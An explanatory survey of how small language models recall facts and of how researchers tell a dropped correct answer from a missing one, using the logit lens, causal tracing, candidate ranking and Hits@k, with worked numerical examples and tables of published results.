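# Factual recall errors in small language models: reading internal states versus scoring the final output

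## How a language model recalls a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word piece) that could come next. In factual recall, the model completes a prompt such as "The capital of Finland is" using only information stored in its parameters during training. Small models, defined here as those with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters, do this badly. The standard measure compares the model's output with an accepted answer and counts every error the same, whether the output is "Stockholm", "the" or a comma.

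Researchers can also record the network's internal values while it processes the question. In some failures, these values favour the correct answer partway through the computation, but the model outputs a different token. How the computation runs determines whether this happened in a given case and what researchers can conclude from it about the model.

### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It has about 117 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "The capital of Finland is" into five tokens, one per word, and the network looks up a starting vector for each.

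From there on each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer makes two additions, one from its attention block and one from its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron: two matrices with a nonlinear function between them). Leaving out normalization, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

where a is the attention block's contribution and m the MLP's. The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention is the only route between positions: each attention head at "is" computes weights over the positions up to and including its own, and adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. It can reach back but never forward. And since layers only ever add, a later layer can remove something only by adding its opposite.

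After the last layer, the vector at "is" alone decides the next token. The model rescales it (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. A long answer takes several rounds, so most layer-by-layer measurements cover only the first answer token, which is the first word piece of the correct answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

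A language model can favor the correct answer over a wrong one and still print neither. Suppose it gives "the" a logit of 14.5, the correct answer "Helsinki" 14.0 and "Stockholm" 12.0. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so "the" is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as "Helsinki", and greedy decoding prints "the". The selection margin, which is the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest rival, is −0.5. The model therefore fails a test that scores only the printed token, even though it gives "Helsinki" more than seven times the probability of "Stockholm".

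In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced prompts of this kind through GPT-2 small. They filled 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries. At each layer they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate vector, in this case the one at the last position. With the layers numbered 0 to 11, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital first overtook it at layer 10, the second-to-last layer.

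### Enrichment and extraction

A prompt asking for the capital of Finland doesn't contain the word "Helsinki", so the model's parameters have to supply it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave what has become the usual account of how they do so. In this account, early MLP blocks add many attributes associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token ("Finland"). Information about the relation ("the capital of") reaches the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and write it at that last position.

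In the Finland prompt the relation comes first, so the vector at "Finland" could in principle hold the capital and little else. That is not possible when the subject comes first, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an example Neel Nanda (2026) works through in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. At the "Jordan" position, attention brings in the information that the previous token was "Michael". The MLP blocks use the combination as a key to look up what the parameters store about him, including basketball and Chicago. Attention cannot reach forward to "sport", so the network looks up these attributes before the relevant one is specified, and selects among them afterwards. Finding "basketball" in the internal state at "Jordan" therefore shows only that the lookup worked, since it would be there even if the prompt were about Jordan's birthplace.

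The evidence for this picture comes from altering the model's internal vectors as it runs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers). They ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they left the prompt intact and the model predicted the fact. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's starting vectors, which made the correct answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run, at one position and one layer. The gain in the correct answer's probability from the second run to the third measures that vector's effect on the prediction. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the vector at the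 subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. When they restored the contributions of MLP and attention blocks separately at that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

Causal tracing locates information in a model but doesn't show how it moves between positions. To study that movement, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero across several neighbouring layers so that one position cannot receive information from another. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. This order matches the account's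 prediction that the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the subject's vector were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Silencing ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut that share by about 88%, while silencing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention block extracted the answer, meaning that it wrote an update at the last position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. MLP blocks did so in 31.3% of prompts. Before extraction, the answer ranked on average around 1,000th in the subject's vector, so a researcher who checked only the top few tokens there would conclude that the model did not know the answer.

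Later studies support the outline of this account more than its details. Lv and colleagues found that attention in GPT-2 small mostly moves the country's name to the last position, where a deep MLP block turns it into the capital, although one attention head could map countries to capitals by itself. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the subject's last token, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct attribute.

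The strongest challenge to the view that facts sit in particular MLP layers comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Hochman and colleagues froze the subject's vector at one layer, copied it into every layer above, and looked for the earliest layer at which the right answer survived. On average, this was between layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Llama and around layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which is consistent with early enrichment. But a typical fact needed several layers working in sequence, often with gaps between them, and in about four cases out of five a second, deeper set of layers could also retrieve it. They conclude that the view is simplistic, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model uses the backup layers when its processing isn't altered.

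A correct answer can rank high in the middle of the network and low at the end because the model is working properly. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for lists, such as three cities in France. At every step, the MLP blocks promoted all the answers, including those already given, such as "Paris", and late layers then suppressed the ones already given. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answer depends on the year and found that recall in four open-weight models involves selecting among competing facts about one subject. Competition between candidates is a normal part of recall, and a model can select the wrong one without any special malfunction.

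Geva and colleagues, Hochman and colleagues, and Yan and Jia all kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. So the usual account describes successful recall, and applying it to failures is an extrapolation.

### Four states behind a wrong output

A model may get the Finland prompt wrong because its parameters never stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for storage by giving a model the Wikipedia passage in which a fact occurs, either cut off just before the answer or ending in a direct question. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version were right. Across 2,150 facts, encoding failures fell from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 23% for the 27-billion-parameter one, so when the smallest model is tested on a fact, there is usually no hidden answer to find.

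A model can also get a fact wrong when its parameters hold the fact but the prompt fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band, yet fail to name the band when asked about the club. In the Gemma 3 family, such recall failures made up a growing share as the models got larger, because storage of facts improved faster than access to them.

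In the third state, the model retrieves the correct answer but scores a wrong one higher. Its intermediate layers carry clear evidence for "Helsinki", but it prints "Stockholm", a near-miss (a wrong answer of the right type). In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found such failures in each of eight models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The invented logits above illustrate the last state, in which the correct answer beats every rival answer but a non-answer token (one that names no answer) ranks first. Ruscio and Thompson found that, without worked examples in the prompt, base models (those without later training to follow instructions) frequently opened with a narrating token, which pushed the answer out of first position. To prevent this, Ruscio and Thompson put three solved questions before every prompt.

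Behaviour alone separates these states poorly. The output can look the same whether the correct answer lost by half a logit or was never retrieved, so the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues count may include answers that the network retrieved but scored below another token. They acknowledge that their storage test can also miss a fact that a different prompt would have elicited. Internal readings can distinguish some of the states that look the same in the output. The usual test compares the correct answer with decoys, which are wrong answers of the same type, such as Stockholm and Oslo. If a specified reading method ranks the correct answer above its decoys at an intermediate layer, the answer is readable. A readable answer that then loses to another token at the output is a dropped answer.

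### What "in mind" means

When a model drops an answer, saying that it "had the right answer in mind" is useful shorthand as long as the phrase stands for something measurable: a named method can decode the correct answer from the model's internal states, and changing that information changes the output. Decoding alone is weak evidence, because a probe (a small classifier trained on internal states) can pick up information that the model never uses.

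A claim about what a model's internal states contain should name the method used to read them. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects without naming them, then looked for the names in the resulting internal states. A similarity measure and activation patching (copying internal activations from one run into another to see what changes) both detected information about the name in all nine combinations of model and description type. A third method, which inserts the state into a fresh prompt and reads the model's next-token prediction, stayed near chance. Because the three methods give different results on whether the name was "in mind", Cárdenas Piepereit reports signals in activations and makes no claim about knowledge or meaning.

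Ruscio and Thompson likewise warn against treating a readable answer as a belief. Later layers may transform or suppress what an earlier one held, and their three reading methods found roughly the same number of readable failures but often identified different ones. A belief would also have to show up across more than one question. Calderon and colleagues say a model "knows" a fact only if it correctly answers four questions about it, covering two phrasings and both directions. A reading from one pass over one prompt falls far short of that standard.

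Small open models suit this work because anyone can download them and record every activation. The weights of the strongest commercial models are closed, which is partly why Calderon and colleagues had to rely on behaviour. Small models can also run on modest hardware. Cárdenas Piepereit ran two of the three models on an ordinary processor and an Apple graphics chip, and compressed the third to fit in 8 gigabytes of memory. Small models also make many errors to study. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of widely varying fame, the eight models that Ruscio and Thompson tested gave a correct full answer to between 13.8% and 28.0% of questions.

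Many of a small model's errors will be fabrications rather than dropped answers. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted recall of scholarly references in 16 models to an S-shaped curve that rises with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, where small models are asked about obscure topics, the output is templated fabrication.

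## Classifying the wrong output before looking inside

Some outputs that score as wrong are correct answers in an unexpected form, and others are not attempts to answer. A researcher can find both by rerunning the model and, for some checks, reading its token probabilities. These checks come before examining the intermediate layers, because a layer-by-layer measurement assumes that the model was about to answer at the position being read. If the next word was going to be "the", a low rank for the correct answer is only weak evidence that the model failed to recall it.

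### Sorting the outputs

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of New Mexico and the output isn't exactly "Santa Fe". The output may be a non-answer token, such as a comma or "the"; a near-miss, such as "Albuquerque", the state's largest city; an accepted answer in another form, such as "Santa Fe, NM"; or something unrelated, such as "1912".

Outputs that give the answer in an accepted form should be removed first, since they aren't errors. Ruscio and Thompson lowercase the output, remove articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and search it for any accepted name of the answer. String matching misses names that nobody listed, so many researchers use a second language model as a judge. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), whose paper has the same main title as Ruscio and Thompson's, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested such a judge against 200 hand-checked labels. The judge agreed with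 93% of the labels, and in 13 of its 14 mistakes it rejected a correct response, such as "114,000" where the answer key had 114,194. About one in eight of the responses it rejected was correct.

Separating near-misses from other wrong outputs requires checking the answer's type. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as an attempt at a fact only if it has a valid type, such as a place name for a question about location. This rule excludes "the", "a" and "with".

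### Asking again

The simplest check on a non-answer token is to let the model continue. If "the" continues as "the city of Santa Fe", the model answered correctly and the one-token test wrongly counted an error. If it continues as "the city of Albuquerque", the error is a near-miss that appears after the first token. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that base models given a short-answer prompt emit filler tokens first, while instruction-tuned models start on the answer immediately.

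Worked examples in the prompt shorten the delay by showing the expected format. Ruscio and Thompson used three examples and tested whether they had this effect. They required more than 70% of fully correct outputs to begin with the first token of an accepted name. In their eight main models, 96.3% to 100% did.

Worked examples can also reduce bias toward particular option letters in multiple-choice tests. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, measures this bias as the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its mix of option letters to match the answer key's. Without examples, the base model Gemma-4-E2B mostly picked "A". Examples cut its bias from 38.3 to 11.2 percentage points, but they did not remove most of the bias in models that scored at chance.

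Rephrasing a question tests whether the answer depends on how the question is worded. Saynova and colleagues treat a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as unconfident if it appears for only one. Rephrasing tests individual answers, and there is no reason to expect it to raise a model's overall score. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions worded like the source text and more natural versions, and found no significant difference.

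Repeated sampling shows what else the model might have answered. The program draws each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one. Sok and colleagues drew 16 responses per question, with step-by-step reasoning, and counted a success if any was right. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 59% of the questions it had initially got wrong.

However, the researcher needs the answer key to pick out the right response. A model that guesses at random among ten equally likely cities has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of naming the correct one at least once in 16 tries. Calderon and colleagues drew eight responses and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. The same model would pass that test about 0.04% of the time.

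### Ranking a fixed list of candidates

A researcher can also compare the probabilities of preselected answers instead of having the model generate one. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) write a full statement for each candidate answer ("The capital of New Mexico is Santa Fe", "... is Albuquerque") and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model passes if the true statement has the highest total. They tested 22 models on 7,731 facts this way. Because the method compares only the listed candidates, it can't select a comma or "the" as the answer, and it scores all of a candidate's tokens, not just the first.

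Choosing from a list, however, is easier than producing an answer. Calderon and colleagues found that when their models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on reversed questions (naming the band from the club) than on direct ones (naming the club from the band). When the models could choose from a list of options, reversed questions were no harder.

Candidate ranking can also go wrong when an answer has several names. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer, so a wrong candidate can win. In an example from Yeom and colleagues, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of different accepted names, "Saint", "St" and "C", had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131. Together they had almost half the probability, but "Mos", at 0.312, was more probable than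 any one of them.

A researcher can sometimes rule this problem out. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition between names cannot change the winner if the probability outside the candidate list is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. If "Santa Fe" has 0.50, "Albuquerque" 0.20 and the other candidates 0.10 in total, all other strings share the remaining 0.20. This is less than the 0.30 gap, so "Santa Fe" would still win.

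Where the result is not safe, Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all accepted names:

P_mass = Σ p(v | question), for every v that begins an accepted name

An error counts as a commitment failure if this sum is at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of errors in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 33% in Llama 3.1 8B.

These figures need careful interpretation because different answers can share a first token. In 372 of the smaller model's 453 commitment failures, the model output a token that begins an accepted name but continued to a different answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have reflected "Adam Levine" rather than "Adam Smith". In the remaining 81 cases, or 2.9% of the model's 2,751 errors, the correct answer had substantial first-token probability, but the model output a token that begins no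 accepted name.

### One question, four scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. A researcher asks one model the New Mexico question in four wordings and scores the outputs in four ways. Exact match requires the whole output to be "Santa Fe". First-token accuracy requires the output to begin with "Santa". Full-answer accuracy accepts any output that gives Santa Fe as the answer. Candidate ranking requires "Santa Fe" to be more probable than Albuquerque, Las Cruces or Roswell.

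| Prompt | Output | Exact match | First token | Full answer | Candidate ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of New Mexico is | the city of Santa Fe | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| What is New Mexico's capital? | It is Santa Fe | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| New Mexico's capital is called | Santa Ana | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| New Mexico's government sits in | Albuquerque | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
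| **Score** | | **0%** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

On this one fact, the same model scores from 0% to 75% depending on the scoring method. First-token scoring fails both correct answers and passes only one answer, which is wrong. The ranking score depends on which candidates the researcher lists. If the list had included Santa Ana, the third row might have been wrong too, and the score would have dropped to 50%.

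A similar mismatch can also occur without filler, when an accepted name begins with a different token from the one the researcher chose as the target. Ruscio and Thompson therefore report first-token failures and full-answer failures separately.

### Hits@k and "submerged" knowledge

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argue that ordinary scoring misses much of what models have stored. They look beyond the most probable token to the top k, and define

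Hits@k = N_k / N

where N is the number of questions and N_k the number for which at least one of the k most probable tokens matches the correct answer. A token matches if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer.

Tao and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from DBpedia (general facts taken from Wikipedia), IMDB (films) and GoodReads (books), each divided by popularity into head, torso and tail. The table gives percentages on the DBpedia head questions for the four smallest models other than Llama 3.1 8B, which scored much like Llama 3 8B.

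| Model | Correct answers | Correct with "unsure" filtered out | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.9 | 9.3 | 46.1 | 87.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 90.5 |

In the paper's headline comparison, Llama 3 8B has a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% on DBpedia. Hits@5 is lower in the detailed results, ranging from 36.9% for the tail to 48.3% for the head. Even so, the gap between Hits@k and ordinary accuracy is very large.

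Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know and included an example of doing so. More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses to DBpedia questions were uninformative ("unsure", an empty string or a repetition). To look for answers behind these responses, Tao and colleagues removed the uninformative tokens, took the most probable token that remained and let the model continue from there. Llama 3 8B gained 3.8 percentage points and Mistral 7B gained 0.2, as the second column of figures shows. The filter recovers far less than Hits@5 would suggest, though it may undercount because it cannot recover a correct answer that ranks below a near-miss.

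The matching rule is also loose. "Atlanta" shares the letters "anta" with "Santa Fe", so a token for the capital of Georgia would count as a hit for the capital of New Mexico. Even with strict matching, a model could score well at a large k by knowing only the category. If it ranked the first tokens of all 50 US state capitals at the top for every state, it would score 100% on Hits@100 without linking any capital to its state.

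Tao and colleagues defend the metric by noting that the gap appears across domains and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy. Neither observation rules out popular guesses as an explanation. Mistral 7B gives the most correct answers in the table and has the lowest Hits@100. This could mean that its answers reflect more of its stored knowledge, or just that its top 100 tokens include fewer fragments of plausible names.

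A better test is to take the subject out of the prompt. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) tried this on masked language models, an older design that fills in blanks. In more than half of the relations studied, the answers predicted with and without a subject had a correlation above 0.6. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) describes replacing the subject with a meaningless token such as "N/A" and reading the distribution over possible answers, which would be flat if the prompt were neutral.

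The wording of a single prompt template can greatly change the probability a model gives to a word. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), the word "science" received 8.3% of the probability on average across the templates for one relation, but 52.8% with one particular template. Averaging over several templates reduces the effect of any one wording.

The blank prompt also supplies a correction. Holtzman and colleagues reweight each candidate by how probable it was before the question. With the blank prompt as the baseline, a simple version is

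score(a) = log p(a | prompt with subject) − log p(a | prompt without subject)

If naming New Mexico raises the probability of "Santa Fe" from 0.001 to 0.10 and of "Albuquerque" from 0.01 to 0.20, the near-miss, "Albuquerque", is still more probable. But naming the state makes the correct answer 100 times more likely and the near-miss only 20 times more likely. The same baseline would work for Hits@k, where only hits beyond those from a blank prompt would be evidence of a stored fact.

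There is some evidence that a high rank reflects more than popularity. Sok and colleagues started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. On questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected 21.6% to 48.6% of errors in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It corrected about two thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, and under a third when it had ranked below 1,000th.

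The token could act as a hint. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates.

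Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about equally often after the correct token (74% of cases) and the wrong one (78%). But it continued with less uncertainty after the correct token in 66.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the model responds to something specific to the fact, but not reliably enough to treat every high-ranking token as a stored answer.

### Guesswork and recall

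Correct outputs are ambiguous too. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored her birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues distinguish four situations. In generic text, the model continues the sentence without offering a fact. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type, but the answer changes when the prompt is paraphrased. In heuristic recall, the answer is stable but comes from a surface cue, such as the sound of a name or an association with the wording. In exact recall, the model retrieves the fact itself.

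They collected clear cases of heuristic recall by asking about invented people. No model can have memorized facts about such people, so a stable answer must come from a cue. For exact recall, they required a correct and stable answer, no detectable cue, and a subject popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have memorized the fact.

Saynova and colleagues also examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built and used for causal tracing. The model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for memorization to be likely. The two groups may overlap. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on each kind of prediction separately, only exact recall showed the clear peak at the subject's last token in the middle layers. A mixture containing one third exact recall still showed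 the peak, so an average over correct answers can show it even when most of them are not exact recall.

The same distinctions apply to near-misses. If a model names Albuquerque as the capital of New Mexico, the answer may be a guess, a habit of naming the largest city, or an answer that scored slightly higher than a stored "Santa Fe". If the answer changes with every rewording and Santa Fe never appears, it is probably a guess. If the model still answers "Albuquerque" when an invented state replaces New Mexico, the wording is producing the answer. The best candidates for a hidden correct answer are near-misses where the correct answer does appear under other wordings or in a good share of samples.

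These labels are estimates. Saynova and colleagues set their thresholds by inspection, use page views as a stand-in for memorization, and acknowledge that their filters let some heuristic cases through.

### "Internal" knowledge measured at the output

Some studies that report internal knowledge never examine a hidden layer. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on classical Chinese and tested whether it could tell real history from invented history. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens of a text:

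PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1}))

The study used 92 prompts of each kind. Mean perplexity was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for fabricated ones, or 2.39 times as high. Prompts that gave real figures fictional actions, such as a poet presenting the emperor with the art of flight, had a mean perplexity of 132.8, or 4.24 times the value for real events. Perplexity separated real from fabricated events in six of eight models across three languages, the exceptions being the two smallest Japanese models.

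Every number here comes from the probabilities the model assigns to text, which are its ordinary output. The knowledge is "internal" only in that it doesn't show in what the model writes. The model continued false premises as fluently as true ones, and it used phrases such as "I do not know" less often for unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than for familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training texts, in which officials claim ignorance out of courtesy before answering confidently. An expression of doubt from a model like this is poor evidence that it lacks the answer.

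The jump in perplexity also doesn't show that the model could answer a question about any given event. Scores varied widely within each group. Familiar phrases may also explain some of the difference. One fragment from the real prompts, about a general marching from Longxi, occurs 40 times in the training corpus, while the two fabricated fragments that Chen and colleagues checked never occur.

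## Reading the prediction at each layer

A model's output shows which token ranked first at the end of the computation, but not which tokens ranked highest earlier. To see those, researchers usually start with the logit lens, which turns the vector at any layer into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. It needs no training and takes little more computation than running the prompt once. It can reveal that a correct answer ranked first near the end of the network before another token overtook it. It can also make it look as though the model dropped a correct answer when it didn't.

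### How the logit lens works

The logit lens takes the two steps that normally follow the last layer and applies them to the vector that leaves an earlier layer ℓ:

logits(ℓ) = W_U · Norm(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalization, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the logits at layer ℓ into the probabilities the model would assign if it stopped at that layer.

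A researcher runs the prompt once and saves the residual stream at the last position after every layer. For each saved vector, the researcher computes the logits and records the rank and probability of the first answer token, its decoys and the token the model printed. The tokens have to match exactly, because many tokenizers have separate tokens for "Helsinki" with and without a leading space, and the relevant one after "is" has the space. Some studies take more than one reading per layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, reads the stream before each layer's attention block and again before its MLP to find where the model suppresses a correct count.

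The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2 XL. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, which often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. The post suggests that the method works because layers only add to the residual stream, so its vectors tend to keep the same coordinate system from one layer to the next. A network could instead rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, but the lens would then give gibberish everywhere except at the end.

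A low rank is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. In another of the post's examples, the text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". The word is already in the prompt, yet it ranks low until the last layers. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens, warn of errors in both directions, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

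### A comma and a "the"

In one example from *interpreting GPT*, the prompt was part of the abstract of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which describes a model with 175 billion parameters. After "model with 175", GPT-2's intermediate layers favoured "million", but its final prediction was a comma. The reported guesses never include the correct word, "billion", so the comma replaced a near-miss at most. The post's rank plots don't show whether "billion" came close, because they track the token GPT-2 finally chose, not the correct one.

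The comma may be part of "175,000", in which case GPT-2 was giving a different wrong number. Generating a few more tokens would show whether this is so. GPT-2 also had no stored fact to recover, because it is older than the GPT-3 paper and could only guess the unit from context.

The Finland prompt is a much better candidate for a dropped answer. In the podcast episode *When Knowledge Battles Noise in GPT Models*, Blackwell describes running "The capital of Finland is" through the 12-layer GPT-2. At layer 11, "Helsinki" was the top token, with a probability of 46%. At layer 12 its probability collapsed, and the model printed "the". "Helsinki" was therefore ahead of every decoy, and readable, one layer before the output. In GPT-2 XL, "Helsinki" reached almost 100% at layer 41 of 48, but "the" still finished narrowly ahead.

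A model that predicts "the" may still go on to give the right answer. When Blackwell let GPT-2 XL continue from "The capital of France is", it produced "the city of Paris", which full-answer scoring would count as correct. Blackwell gives no such continuation for Finland, so it's unclear whether either model lost the answer or was about to give it in a longer phrase.

This is a single demonstration, and the episode comes with no code or table of results. Blackwell also says that the high probability in GPT-2 XL holds for about ten layers, but only seven layers follow layer 41. The closest thing to a reproduction is Lv and colleagues' work on capitals in the same 12-layer model. The capital first overtook the country's name at their layer 10, which is Blackwell's layer 11 because they count from 0. They also found that the final layer suppressed correct predictions in every model they studied,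 from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with or without worked examples in the prompt. These results support the rise and fall that Blackwell describes, but they don't show how often the fall is large enough for "the" to become the top prediction.

The same two kinds of token also compete during training. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for following a model's predictions across training, tracked predictions for the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" in 38 saved versions of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. The final-layer probability of "the" peaked midway through training and then declined. "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000 and first became the top prediction at step 8,000. The partly trained model still assigned some probability to "the", even though the prompt already contained the filler that GPT-2 XL had generated itself.

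### When a probability falls but the evidence doesn't

A collapse in probability sounds as if the last layer erased the answer. It may only have raised something else. Suppose a model's last layer changes the logits of four tokens as follows, and suppose for simplicity that these four make up the whole vocabulary:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
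| Helsinki | 5.0 | 47% | 5.5 | 18% |
| the | 4.5 | 29% | 6.5 | 49% |
| comma | 4.0 | 17% | 6.0 | 30% |
| Stockholm | 3.0 | 6% | 3.5 | 2% |

"Helsinki" falls from 47% to 18% and from first place to third, even though its logit rises by 0.5. The layer raises the logits of "the" and the comma by 2 each, which reduces the other tokens' share of the probability after softmax and moves the selection margin from +0.5 to −1.0. The evidence for "Helsinki" over "Stockholm" is no weaker, since its logit is 2 higher both before and after the layer, making it about 7.4 times as probable.

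Now suppose the last layer had also swapped the final scores of the two cities, leaving "Stockholm" at 5.5 and "Helsinki" at 3.5. The model would still print "the", but the wrong capital would be 7.4 times as probable as the right one. The correct answer would have lost its lead over the wrong capital as well as first place. We can distinguish these cases by reading a decoy's logit, but not from the printed token or the probability of "Helsinki" alone.

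A rise of 0.5 in a token's logit is informative only in comparison with other tokens. Lv and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the answer's logit. Subtracting a decoy's logit instead also provides a comparison, and it addresses the question more directly. Blackwell reports that both the attention block and the MLP in GPT-2's last layer pushed against the correct answer, which suggests that more happened than a rise in "the". But without a figure for "Stockholm" or another capital, we can't tell whether they pushed against "Helsinki" in particular or city names in general.

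A late fall in a word's probability can also be the right behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a 28-layer model prompted not to use a certain word. The word's probability peaked at around layer 25 and then fell when the model complied, but kept rising when it didn't.

### How often the correct answer takes the lead

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, compared a model's outputs on facts that it got right in one wording and wrong in another. They took facts from CounterFact and wrote several wordings for each type of question, which gave more than 30,000 prompts for the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

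For each pair, they applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and checked how often a given token ranked first or in the top five before the output layer:

| Token tracked | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, in runs with a right output | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, in runs with a wrong output | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| First token of the wrong output | 68.0% | 92.7% |

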